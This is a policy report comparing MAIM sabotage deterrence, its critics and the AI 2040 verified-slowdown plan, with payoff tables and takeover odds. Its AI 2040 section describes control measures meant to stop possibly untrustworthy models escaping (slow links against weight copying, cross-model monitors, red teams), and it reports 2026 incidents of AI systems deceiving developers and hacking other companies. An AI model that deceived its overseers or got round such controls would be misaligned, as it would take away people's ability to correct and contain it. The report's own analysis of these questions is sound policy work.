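The numbers in this example were invented for this report to show the logic. Suppose China is watching an American project. It counts sole American control of superintelligence as a loss of 100 and war with the United States as a loss of 200. A cyberattack has a 50 per cent chance of stopping the project and a 2 per cent chance of starting a war, so the risk of war adds 4 to China's expected loss. A missile strike has an 80 per cent chance of stopping the project but a 30 per cent chance of starting a war, which adds 60. The table shows China's expected loss.

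| Chance that the project succeeds if left alone | Do nothing | Cyberattack | Missile strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 6.5 | 61 |
| 40% | 40 | 24 | 68 |
| 90% | 90 | 49 | 78 |

At 5 per cent, China should hold off. Once the chance rises above 8 per cent, a cyberattack becomes its best option and remains so even at 90 per cent. But if the United States improves its defences until a cyberattack works only one time in ten, the expected loss after a cyberattack in the 90 per cent case rises to 85, and the missile strike becomes China's best option. Better computer security can therefore make a physical attack more likely, which supports the paper's advice against heavy hardening.

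A separate calculation shows whether the threat deters the Americans. Suppose winning is worth 100 to them, the project costs 10, and they also count the risk of war as a loss of 4. With a 40 per cent chance of success, the project is worth 30 without sabotage. If Chinese cyberattacks work half the time, it is still worth 6, so the Americans carry on. They do better to stay out only if sabotage works more than 65 per cent of the time, but China gains from attacking at any success rate above 10 per cent. Between 10 and 65 per cent, China attacks, the United States races anyway, and both risk war.

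Tabletop exercises have had similar results. David Abecassis works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that wants an international halt to frontier AI. Writing in a personal capacity in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), he reports that players acting for the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's projects in secret, and that both projects continued at a slower pace. Even physical strikes had not stopped development in any game he had seen. He admits that the sample is small, and players may take risks that real leaders would not.

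In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (December 2025), Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy estimated a roughly 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. He gave a 60 per cent chance that China would then delay American development by at least six months through sabotage, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. These are one researcher's judgments, but multiplied together they give only about a 25 per cent chance that all three happen, so the plan would probably fail even though each step is more likely than not to work.

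### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

The name MAIM deliberately echoes mutual assured destruction, or MAD, the Cold War situation in which either superpower could destroy the other even after being hit first. Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that made MAD work. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, the victim can see it coming, and it is clear who fired. The victim's own weapons would survive and very probably get through. The weapons do not launch themselves, and both sides understand all of this. In their view, AI clearly lacks four of the seven, since there is no obvious moment to respond to, development may be hard to see, an attack may be hard to trace, and governments do not yet think in these terms. They consider the other three doubtful.

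Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this is the wrong test because MAD depends on retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM depends on stopping a project before it succeeds. They argue that states therefore don't need weapons that survive a first strike. Developers also don't need to know who would attack them, because expecting sabotage from somebody gives them reason to hold back. They offer American action against Iran's nuclear programme as a closer comparison.

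That answers most of the list, but it also gives up the best evidence in MAIM's favour, which is that no nuclear power attacked another with nuclear weapons during the Cold War. Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, thinks MAIM reverses the logic of MAD. He argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the nuclear peace held because neither side could gain by striking first, while under MAIM both sides constantly threaten to do so. The Iranian example is also less reassuring than it looks, because Iran had no nuclear weapons with which to answer an attack, while the United States and China both have them.

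### Detection, red lines, dispersed compute and escalation

Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) appeared in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits. Arnold argues that governments could miss a rival's progress because they would watch chips, compute and data centres, although a better algorithm can matter just as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that cost much less than its American competitors, and senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them. Governments could also attack by mistake. For example, if China bought chips in bulk for a national cloud service, Washington might think it was racing to build superintelligence. Spying adds to the danger because the agents who measure a rival's progress can also steal its methods.

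Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor information makes war more likely, but say that this is true of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They argue that inspections would reduce the problem and that the threat of sabotage gives states a reason to accept them. Abecassis had already pointed out that this is circular, because a government needs inspections to know when to threaten and a believable threat to get inspections. Espionage may be enough to start the process. But companies often keep their best models private, as OpenAI did with the model that took part in the Hugging Face attack, so a rival that watches only public products will have out-of-date information.

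Red lines are even harder to draw, because automated AI research does not begin on a particular day. A company might let AI do 60 per cent of its research, then 80, then 95, without any single step being large enough to justify an attack. Abecassis adds that abilities tend to improve together, so a model trained to be better at ordinary programming will probably also be better at AI research, and developers can't reliably predict by how much.

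Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a vague line can still deter. American generals have suggested that a destructive enough cyberattack on the country's infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never said exactly how destructive, and nobody has taken down the power grid. States could begin with a rough line and make it clearer through talks or small acts of sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja concede, however, that "AGI" is too vague a threshold to work.

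Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or the gathering of compute in large data centres, both of which inspectors could see. This would probably work better as deterrence, but it would also stop much ordinary AI development. That is hard to reconcile with the paper's third part, which calls for a stronger American AI industry.

Critics object that if compute is dispersed, there may be no decisive target to hit. Wildeford and Delaney say that developers could spread training over many sites, move it underground or rebuild after an attack. RAND published its critique, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), in March 2025, about a week after *Superintelligence Strategy* came out. Mazarr, summarising the critique later, says that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland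 without using nuclear weapons. According to Abecassis, even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of the machines it could have reached.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that today's data centres are too large and hot to bury easily, and that dispersing or hardening them would take time and money that a country in a race cannot spare. Attackers could also target the supply chain for the best AI chips, which they think a powerful state could block for months or years. This is a good argument about the near future, but it gets weaker as developers learn to train across distant sites. For that period, the paper proposes AI-assisted inspection, using tools that Arnold notes do not exist yet.

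The most serious objection is escalation. Rehman and his co-authors warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other so nervously that it misreads what it sees. Wildeford and Delaney think the United States could deter China from sabotage. The 2018 US nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, and China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to nuclear retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja cite the same threat to show that vague red lines work. If the threat protects the power grid, it also protects the data centres that run on it, which makes the third step of the ladder much more dangerous for China.

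Hendrycks and Khoja repeat that the danger comes from building superintelligence and would be worse without agreed steps. They also argue that MAIM can be useful even when it fails to deter, because a country that races despite warnings has to spend heavily on protection and reveals its intentions through its behaviour. But by then its rivals face a hostile state that is close to superintelligence and has defences they may be unable to break, which is the situation MAIM was supposed to prevent.

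### MIRI's "threat of sabotage" world

In May 2025, MIRI's governance team compared a world of mutual sabotage with three alternatives in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. In the first, countries build the means to halt AI development everywhere and later use them. In the second, the American government runs a national project to win the race. In the third, governments leave companies mostly alone. The team rated each for four kinds of catastrophe.

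| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting tyranny or other bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-touch regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The ratings are the team's judgments, and they favour the halt that MIRI already wanted. The team still rates the risk of losing control as lower under sabotage than in the two scenarios in which development runs at full speed, because sabotage slows everyone down, but it rates the risk of war under sabotage as high.

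The team also identified a practical difficulty with computer security. Companies would have to protect their models well enough to keep out criminals and terrorists, but leave them open enough for foreign governments to watch and damage. No one knows whether any level of security meets both requirements, or how much leeway there would be. A method that a foreign agency uses to break in may work for a well-funded gang a year later, so the paper's first part partly conflicts with its second. MIRI regards the sabotage scenario as unacceptably dangerous. It is mainly interested in how states could move from there to a verified halt, and later drafted an international agreement for that purpose.

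### RAND's scenarios and its own proposals

RAND has no single position on AGI, and some of its work makes no recommendation. In September 2025, RAND and Perry World House, a University of Pennsylvania institute, published *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a set of papers by specialists in AI, international relations and national security. The papers cover how instability might begin before anyone has AGI, how the race itself could cause conflict, and what could happen to the nuclear balance. The collection helps officials see what might go wrong, but unlike *Superintelligence Strategy*, it doesn't offer a doctrine to adopt.

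RAND researchers have also questioned whether there is the kind of race that MAIM assumes. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* describes a marathon in which the advantage goes to the country that spreads AI most widely through its economy, rather than a sprint won by the first country to reach AGI, and sets out a national strategy for spreading it. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, measures success by the gains from AI minus the costs of accidents, misuse and disruption, so a country with slightly weaker models could come out ahead if it handled failures better. Chorev and Predd (2025), in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, instead ask how Washington should plan for a sudden crisis. They note that the attacks of 11 September 2001 and Russia's invasion of Ukraine overturned the plans of presidents who had wanted to focus on other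 things.

Two RAND proposals are direct alternatives to MAIM. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter an enemy's AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the race or slow it. Karl Mueller had also worked on the critique of MAIM a year earlier. Mazarr's proposal, Resilient Equilibrium, begins with formal American and Chinese promises not to attack each other's AI programmes. It adds better intelligence, enough investment to avoid falling far behind, and protection for the whole society against AI-assisted attacks and accidents.

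The two camps give opposite advice about data centres. Mazarr would hide, disperse and harden them so that nobody is tempted to strike, while Hendrycks and Khoja think that a heavily hardened race would cause panic. Who is right depends largely on how suddenly superintelligence arrives. Mazarr expects it to come in many small steps and unevenly across fields, with no single moment when one side could take everything. In the payoff example, that would keep the figure in the first column of the table low, and China would have little reason to attack however well American data centres were defended. If recursive self-improvement produced a large lead within months, that figure would be high and hardened data centres would provoke missile strikes. Resilience also does little about an AI system that escapes its developer's control, since the same defences would protect that system.

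### Reception and adoption

Strategists took the paper seriously but mostly disagreed with its central idea. Critics at RAND, MIRI and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy all credited it with raising the problem early. One proposal, *AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence*, extends MAIM from two powers to several. The Washington Examiner's *Mutually assured malfunction and the new AI cold war* attributed some of the attention to the Cold War acronym.

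In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, MAIM's proponents asked the United States to state openly that a rival's bid for superintelligence would provoke retaliation, and to expand its ability to carry out cyberattacks. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the political arm of Hendrycks's organisation, urged policymakers to implement the strategy. Both appeals came from the paper's authors or their allies, so neither counts as outside support.

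Members of Congress have shown more interest in the general problem of AGI and national security than in deterrence as an answer to it. In September 2025 Representatives Bill Foster and Ted Lieu, both Democrats, joined about 80 people, including experts from RAND, at a meeting on the subject in the Capitol. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) summarizes the meeting and lists six policy options from it, which include independent testing of models, war games and a government hub for advanced AI risk, but not a threat to sabotage foreign projects.

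No government is known to have adopted MAIM. Mazarr found that neither the American nor the Chinese government seemed to be thinking in those terms. American officials assumed that their country was ahead and would stay ahead, while most reports on Chinese views described a gradual contest in which putting AI to use mattered as much as having the best model. Intelligence agencies may well have secretly prepared attacks on foreign data centres, since such preparation is part of their normal work. But a threat can only deter a rival that knows about it, and neither government has publicly said which AI project it would attack or when.

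## AI 2040 and the plan for a verified slowdown

*AI 2040: Plan A* describes how the United States and China could agree to slow AI development and inspect each other's data centres to verify compliance, instead of threatening each other with sabotage. The AI Futures Project, a small American research nonprofit, published it on 9 July 2026. The nonprofit's executive director, Daniel Kokotajlo, presented part of the argument to the US Senate in September.

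### From AI 2027 to AI 2040

Kokotajlo's job at OpenAI included forecasting the future of AI. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) says he resigned because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly and because he wanted to speak more freely. In April 2025 he and his colleagues published *AI 2027*, a forecast in the form of a story. In it, AI systems take over AI research in 2027 and superintelligence follows within the year. The story then splits into two endings. In one, the United States and China keep racing and lose control of their systems, while in the other, the leading developer slows down in time.

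Vice President JD Vance read the AI 2027 scenario, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Tportal's Croatian news report *Autor zlokobnog scenarija 'AI 2027' sada ima plan za 'spas čovječanstva'* adds that Vance acknowledged this in 2025 and said he was seriously worried. But there is little sign that the scenario changed policy in the year before Anthropic announced Mythos.

The year in the title of *AI 2027* was never a firm prediction. When the team began writing, Kokotajlo gave roughly even odds of events moving as fast as the scenario describes. By the time they finished, his median date for AGI was 2028 and his co-authors' medians ranged from 2031 to 2035, according to *What Is AI 2040?*, a guide from a Japanese consultancy (Hamamoto, 2026). In August 2026 the team judged that events were moving 70 to 90 per cent as fast as in *AI 2027*. *AI 2040* puts fully automated AI research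 in 2030 if nobody intervenes.

Thomas Larsen led the work on the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* and had the final say on its content. Kokotajlo, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt wrote it with him. It is a 90-page story with more than a dozen technical supplements. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a mostly favourable review on the forum LessWrong, places it halfway between science fiction and a proposed treaty. *AI 2040* describes its plan as "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction", although the authors do mean to predict what would follow if governments adopted it.

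They chose a story because of a test they call scenario scrutiny, in which a policy's author writes a detailed, plausible, step-by-step account of how the policy succeeds. They argue that most AI proposals turn out to be less likely to work than they seemed, or to have worse side effects. In *Plan A*, Larsen (2026) asks other groups to do the same for rival proposals, and lists *Superintelligence Strategy* and OpenAI's policy paper among those that nobody has worked through in as much depth. The test is useful because the author has to specify who does what and when. It reveals much less about the first step, which the author can simply assume.

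### The deal of 2029

In the story, Congress passes a transparency law in 2027 that makes little difference. AI dominates the 2028 election. In 2029 the new president declares that the race must end and proposes international cooperation, and China accepts. Its leaders have been worrying about unemployment, social unrest, AI that nobody controls, and what the United States might do to them if it got superintelligence first. The blogger Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, adds in *Introducing Plan A* that China is losing the race, so an enforced tie would suit it.

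The first year's measures are crude so that both sides can check them easily. Owners of large data centres, and the chip factories that supply them, declare their major purchases and sales. Each country sends inspectors to the other's sites. All new training stops, but companies can keep selling access to their existing models. Each side fits the other's data centres with devices that confirm no training is happening. Other countries then join, and by the end of the year most of the world belongs to a body called the Consortium.

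Research restarts in 2030, with companies publishing nearly everything about how they build their models while customers' use of those models stays private. Kokotajlo told Axios that developers should disclose "everything but the model weights" so that outsiders can check their work. Rival companies could then warn about a dangerous method, and a chief executive or a government would find it very hard to build secret loyalties into a model. Kokotajlo expects the companies to dislike this, according to tportal. Dozens of companies in many countries catch up with the leaders because the methods are public and progress at the frontier is slower.

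The authors want that result. Much of their fear is that one person or a small group will control the world's only superintelligence, and no one can become a dictator through a lead that everyone shares. Boaz Barak, who works at OpenAI, praised this part of the plan because many safety proposals instead confine the best models to a few companies and governments.

The Consortium also steers developers towards using more compute rather than inventing better algorithms, because a government can switch off a data centre but cannot recall a leaked algorithm.

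### How inspectors would find the chips

To verify the slowdown, inspectors must confirm that known data centres are doing what their owners say and that there are no large unknown ones. AI 2040 measures compute in H100-equivalents, named after a widely used Nvidia chip.

In the scenario, companies that have bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents, worth about $100 million, declare their chips first. Within a year the rules apply to every company with more than 0.001 per cent of the world's compute, or about 2,800 H100-equivalents. Investigators cannot trace around 1 per cent of sales, mostly because smugglers kept no customer records or the chips are no longer in use. Satellite images later reveal half of these chips in data centres, and the two governments offer cash and an amnesty to anyone who comes forward about the rest. By the end of the first year, each side is confident that the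 other is hiding no more than about 1 per cent of AI compute. Alexander's estimate differs slightly from the project's. He says the two governments could track down 98.5 per cent of existing chips.

If 2,800 H100-equivalents are 0.001 per cent of the total, the total is 280 million. The one per cent that a state could be hiding is then 2.8 million, worth about $18 billion at the scenario's prices. "AI 2040" argues that a hidden project would grow slowly, because inspectors in the chip factories would cut it off from new supplies. By 2034 the declared stock in the scenario has reached 60 billion H100-equivalents, more than 20,000 times the hidden stock. Alexander reports the team's calculation that a state with 1.5 per cent of today's compute would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage.

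That calculation limits how long the agreement can safely last, and total research transparency could shorten that time by giving a secret project the best published methods in the world. Steering research away from new algorithms reduces the problem, but somebody will still find some. Alexander expects that an ordinary university's computers may eventually be able to train a dangerous system, and then no inspection scheme of this kind would work.

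The monitoring equipment does not fully exist yet. Alexander thinks it would take one or two years to get ready, and has recommended grants to organisations working on it. Independent research gives his optimism some support. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025), a University of Oxford report, outlines workable ways to verify international AI agreements and argues that early investment would reduce costs and security concerns. Harack is much less hopeful about detailed rules for mobile devices that contain AI, especially weapons. This matters for the scenario's later years, when the great powers also agree on how to divide up the world's robots.

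### A moving ceiling, then a pause

From 2030 to 2035 the existing companies keep training better models, but only in monitored data centres and up to a shared capability ceiling. The United States and China raise the ceiling together and stop in 2035, when AI equals the best human experts in every field.

Because these systems may not be trustworthy, AI 2040 relies on control, meaning security that would hold even if a model were trying to get out. The data centres' outside connections are so slow that copying a model's weights over them would take decades. Guards search people entering or leaving for storage devices. Models from other companies and countries monitor everything the AI does and report anything suspicious to human monitors, while teams of people and AI systems constantly try to break through these defences. Alexander admits that none of this would contain a true superintelligence,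 so the plan keeps the ceiling below that level.

During the pause, huge numbers of expert-level AI systems work on alignment. Humans use them cautiously at first, for research that humans can check, and give them more freedom as evidence of their honesty improves. Alignment becomes a mature science in 2038, people begin to trust the systems in 2039, and regulators start to relax the limits in 2040.

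The plan ends with people having handed so much over to AI by 2040 that they could no longer shut it all down. In Alexander's account, human governments still decide day-to-day policy, but aligned AI systems control the nuclear missiles and would refuse an order to launch them unless there were good reason. The slowdown is meant to make that transfer safe, so it will not satisfy anyone who wants people to stay in charge permanently. The date matters less than whether the transfer is safe, and Alexander thinks people should wait until 2100 if the AI systems themselves advise it.

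### The citizen's dividend and the destruction of compute

The scenario's slow path is still extremely fast by ordinary standards. The American economy grows by about 50 per cent in 2032. Machines do 20 per cent of all work by value that year and 85 per cent in 2035. The employment rate falls from 52 per cent in 2033 to 17 per cent in 2038.

To make up for lost wages, the American government charges for permits to run compute and robots and shares most of the revenue among all adults. In the current version, Hamamoto reports, this citizen's dividend starts at $45,000 per person in 2032 and reaches about $1 million in 2035, in 2025 dollars. By 2040 nobody in the country has an income below $10 million. People elsewhere get an average of $1,200 at first and $9,000 later. AI 2040 describes that gap as a concession to political reality. According to the paper, the exact amounts are uncertain,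 and land and other things that machines cannot make more of would cost much more than they do now.

If the agreement breaks down, each side loses compute, which AI 2040 calls "mutually assured compute destruction". Under MAIM, a state attacks a rival's project against the rival's will, whereas here both governments deliberately put their own data centres within the other's reach. China builds new ones in Canada, and the United States builds in Mongolia. If the deal collapsed, American and Canadian forces would move to seize the Chinese sites, and China would destroy the sites before they could be seized. The reverse would happen in Mongolia. A government that broke the agreement to race ahead would therefore lose much of the hardware it needed. A later summary of the plan for policymakers also recommends self-destruct switches.

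Destroying a data centre in this way need not kill anyone, which is an improvement on nuclear deterrence. But by 2035 that hardware would be doing most of the work in the economy, so destroying it would cause a depression on both sides. Leaders might well hesitate to do that over a small violation, and a careful cheat would keep the violations small. Kyle Corbitt, one of the plan's critics, also could not see Canadian voters accepting thousands of Chinese data centres if Canada was chosen because it was a soft target.

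### The five plans and their odds

The scenario branches in 2029, and the authors compare Plan A with four other courses the United States could take. Lifland wrote the detailed comparison, which also includes a variant of Plan C, and Hamamoto sets out the estimates. The third column gives the time between AI that can do all of a company's coding and AI that could seize power. Columns three to five give Lifland's medians, and the last column gives the range across five of the authors.

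| Plan | What the United States does | Time available | Avoids AI takeover | Great future | Chance it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: Verified slowdown | Agrees an inspected slowdown with China, with open research | 6 years | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B: Fight China | Sabotages Chinese projects and spends the extra lead on safety | 2–3 years | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+: Domestic regulation | Slows its own companies by law, without sabotage | 1.5 years | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
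| C: Burn the lead | Leaves it to the leading company to give up part of its lead | 1.1 years | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
| D: Race | Lets companies go at nearly full speed | 1 year | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |
| S: Shut it all down | Seeks a worldwide halt of at least a few years | No estimate | No estimate | No estimate | Counted under "other" |

All five authors who gave odds think Plan D is the most likely. Lifland has little confidence in the exact figures, but he is confident that Plan A is substantially better than B, C or D. His outcome estimates assume that governments attempt each plan from early 2029, so they leave out the difficulty of persuading anyone to try. If a campaign moved five percentage points of probability from Plan D to Plan A, the chance of a great future would rise by only 1.6 points on Lifland's figures.

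The authors also disagree about how bad a race would be. Kokotajlo sees a 10 per cent chance of avoiding takeover under Plan D, while Greenblatt sees 55 per cent. All the authors' estimates for Plan A are between 70 and 81 per cent. Plan A would therefore improve the odds far more by Kokotajlo's estimates than by Greenblatt's, but both leave a risk of catastrophe that no regulator would accept in another industry. These estimates can change quickly. By the time Kokotajlo discussed the plan on a Lawfare podcast, he had already changed his estimate of how likely policymakers were to adopt it.

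The choice between Plan A and Plan S, a shutdown, is closer than the table suggests. The authors say they are sympathetic to a shutdown and that it might be better than Plan A, which they recommend. A shutdown is simpler, so inexpert regulators would be less likely to botch it. The authors prefer Plan A because they expect a shutdown to collapse within about a decade. Alignment researchers would have only old models to study in the meantime, and the race would then resume with less progress on safety.

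### The argument over the premise

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, collected the reactions in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. He does not endorse the plan, but he defends it against most of its critics.

The journalist Timothy B. Lee found it all so implausible that he was not sure where to start. He described an "epistemic chasm" between people who believe that superintelligence implies near-omnipotence and people like him who do not, and said each side struggles to believe the other is serious. Mowshowitz concedes that he has found no argument that persuades people who share Lee's view, and thinks they should oppose the plan and say so.

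The AI incidents of 2026 suggest that AI systems can deceive their developers and break into other companies' computers, but they do not resolve Lee's doubt about how much power extra intelligence would give a system in a world where factories, armies and experiments take time. AI 2040's argument depends on that power being very great, since otherwise a year's lead would not endanger anyone and the inspections would cost more than they were worth.

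Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, does not know which side is right and looked for a deal that both could accept. They could agree now on a list of alarming events, such as unemployment above 25 per cent, and consider a slowdown if enough of them happened by a certain date. Sceptics should be willing to sign because they expect none of the events to occur. Mowshowitz likes the idea in theory but doubts that anyone would keep to it, since people have already crossed many supposed red lines. The slowdown might also come too late if the most important change happened inside a company before unemployment rose.

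### Economic doubts and selective optimism

James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, criticised the economics of AI 2040. Hamamoto reports that Pethokoukis doubted there was any scenario with 50 per cent growth in one year "that isn't really science fantasy". He thought even 50 per cent over five years would be extraordinary for a country as rich as the United States. He also questioned whether people would put up with employment falling as far as the authors expect.

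Mowshowitz agrees that AI 2040 is too optimistic about growth and calls this perhaps the strongest criticism, but he does not think it damages the plan. He is right about the inspections, since inspectors would count chips the same way whether the economy grew by 5 per cent or 50. He is less clearly right about the politics, because the plan's appeal to voters who are losing their jobs depends on the dividend. Slower growth would leave less to share out, although fewer people would need it.

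Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who had critiqued the plan while the team was writing it, objected to its "selective optimism". AI 2040 describes what the team hopes people will do in some places and what it thinks would happen in others, so readers cannot easily tell recommendations from predictions. Ngo also wanted a slower handover to AI, fewer dates and less emphasis on a race with China. Larsen pointed him to a supplement that separates the hopeful parts from the realistic ones. Mowshowitz replied that people in Washington already think in terms of a race and would ignore a scenario that did not.

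Alexander explains that the scenario has America make only good choices, while every other country behaves naturally and cheats when it has reason to. This makes it a fair test of whether the agreement would survive foreign cheating, but not of whether it would survive an American president who wanted to leave, even though both countries have to keep to it for 11 years.

### A shutdown instead?

Nate Soares of MIRI, which favours an international halt, called *AI 2040* the best concrete vision of a good future he had seen. But he doubts the plan would work, because he expects the people and AI systems studying alignment together during the long pause to agree on wrong answers. He thinks the honest conclusion would probably be that nobody should build superintelligence with anything like current methods, but that people who had spent years and trillions of dollars trying to build it would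 be unlikely to accept this. He thinks the best hope for Plan A is that it produces enough alarming evidence to make world leaders switch to Plan S.

This objection is hard to answer because the plan depends on people being able to tell good alignment research from bad, and the AI systems producing that research would be as capable as the best human experts and far more numerous. But MIRI's alternative has to last until someone solves alignment without help from better models, which might take many decades. So the disagreement is partly about how hard alignment is and partly about how long governments can keep to an agreement.

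The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok objected from the opposite direction. He asked what a pause in 2023 could have taught anybody about making Mythos safe, given that safety methods have improved along with the models. Larsen answered that under the plan, developers would scale up quickly to expert-level AI and only then pause, with much more powerful systems to study. That answers Tabarrok's point about early pauses fairly well, but not his complaint that governments would take on large new powers without knowing what solution they were waiting for.

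### Would Washington or Beijing agree?

Many critics doubted that either government would sign. Yishan Wong, a former chief executive of Reddit, thought that China might accept equality with the United States in AI but never an agreement that kept it in second place. The scenario gives his worry some support, because the powers divide compute and robots so that the United States gets 35 per cent, China 20 per cent and everyone else 45 per cent. This is not the tie that Alexander thought would attract Beijing. Mowshowitz accepts that terms acceptable to both would be hard to find, but points out that peace treaties often look impossible until they are signed.

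Arms control has a mixed record. Alexander notes that the START and New START treaties on nuclear weapons held for decades before Russia and the United States let New START lapse in 2026, while the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. Plan A would have to last longer than the Iran agreement, but would not have to last as long as the START treaties.

A reader of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* announcement asked why the American government would leave such a powerful technology in private hands when it could take over the companies. *AI 2040* includes a version of this in Plan B, in which the president merges the main American developers into one project and other countries then have no way to check what it is doing. But a government that had nationalised its AI companies might find it easier to negotiate with China than one that had to persuade several angry chief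 executives.

Some opponents would object to the controls even if both governments accepted them. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, said that the plan violated at least the spirit of the First and Fourth Amendments, which protect free speech and privacy, and called it "a recipe for authoritarianism". Alexander replies in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* that the rules mostly cover factories, large buyers and data centres, which would have to register and submit to inspection. The United States already treats makers and sellers of addictive medicines similarly. The comparison fits registration, but it does not cover the duty to publish research or the requirement that chips carry software that would let either Washington or Beijing halt them. A court would probably examine those two requirements most closely.

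### From a treaty to domestic limits

Kokotajlo knew the plan was unlikely to persuade the politicians then in office. He told Axios it was still good to recommend the right thing "even if you think that your audience is probably not going to listen". He expects a president to panic about AI one day, and wants ideas like Plan A to be familiar by then.

Late in July, more than 1,000 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberate pacing. A week later, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggested that it may be better to start with regulation at home and expand to an international agreement later, reversing the order in the project's scenario, where the deal with China comes before serious domestic regulation. The paper argues that American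 limits would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to imitate and fewer good methods to steal.

They put forward four options and called all of them tentative:

1. A temporary pause on improving frontier models, including models that companies keep for internal use.
2. Minimum shares of compute for particular purposes, for example 70 per cent for serving customers and 25 per cent for safety research that companies must publish.
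3. A ban on using the newest models for AI research. Companies could use only those that had finished training at least nine months before.
4. A ceiling on risk, which independent assessors with access to the companies would enforce.

The team thinks the fourth option would be best if governments could run it well. Its example is a limit of 1 per cent a month on the existential risk from each company. Three companies at that limit would create a roughly 40 per cent chance of disaster over a year and a half. The team acknowledges that this is enormously high, and compares it with the American aviation standard of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. The figures are only illustrative, and in the same example racing at full speed would carry a 75 per cent risk. But a limit on compute is much easier to audit, because assessors of risk would have to distinguish 1 per cent from 3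 per cent for a kind of event that has never happened. They would be making educated guesses under heavy pressure from the companies.

A one-page summary for policymakers followed on 9 September. It reduced the plan to finding the world's AI compute, pausing training while verification improves, and then restarting research under safety rules with full transparency. For the near term, it recommended tracking compute, enforcing existing export controls, hiring more AI experts into government and funding research on verification. A government could take these near-term steps without believing that superintelligence is close.

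On 30 September Kokotajlo testified before a Senate subcommittee on homeland security (Liu 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). The hearing was mainly about the attack on Hugging Face. Kokotajlo put the chance that AI would do all AI research by the end of 2028 at about 50 per cent. He asked for much more transparency, complaining that OpenAI had let outside investigators look into only one of several incidents and had given them six days on its premises. He also asked for a smaller share of compute to go to AI research and development, suggesting a figure such as 10 per cent. Recent estimates put the share at OpenAI and Anthropic at about half. His five-minute statement did not mention a deal with China.

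The senators raised China anyway. Gary Peters, a Democrat, said that policymakers were between "a rock and a hard place", because slowing down could put the country at a disadvantage. Joni Ernst, a Republican, was sure that China would not pause if America did. Ruben Gallego, another Democrat, doubted that a government which restricts the internet so tightly would let AI agents operate unchecked. The chairman, the Republican Josh Hawley, was more interested in making companies pay for the damage their systems cause. Ernst's objection is a good one against a pause by the United States alone, and "AI 2040" proposes verification to address it. Leading with domestic limits had invited the criticism that the original plan was designed to avoid.

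Kokotajlo also spoke by video at a New York City Council hearing on 5 October. Dugan reports in *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails* that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind had themselves called for an American-led global body to set safety standards. The US government had dismissed such ideas.

The team's proposal of 18 November is narrower still. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies log every job that runs on their chips, sort the jobs by whether they help to make models more capable, and publish the totals after an independent audit. Sorting the jobs is hard because much safety research also improves a model's abilities. Larsen and Dean would count any work with that effect as capabilities research. In their example, a company cuts the share of its compute used for capabilities research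 from 64 to 19 per cent and uses most of the freed compute to serve paying customers.

They roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay runaway AI progress by a year. They think this is probably too little to prevent a takeover, and want governments to use the year to set up Plan A or Plan S. Congress could not have passed such a cap in the six weeks between the proposal and its suggested starting date, so only the AI companies could have met that date.

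## The Institute for Progress and the case for pacing AI development

Like the AI Futures Project, which suggested domestic limits, the Institute for Progress responded to the employees' letter of July 2026. The Washington think tank usually works to speed up scientific research and innovation, but nine days after the letter it published 23 recommendations to prepare the American government to slow the riskiest AI research if that becomes necessary.

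### The letter from inside the companies

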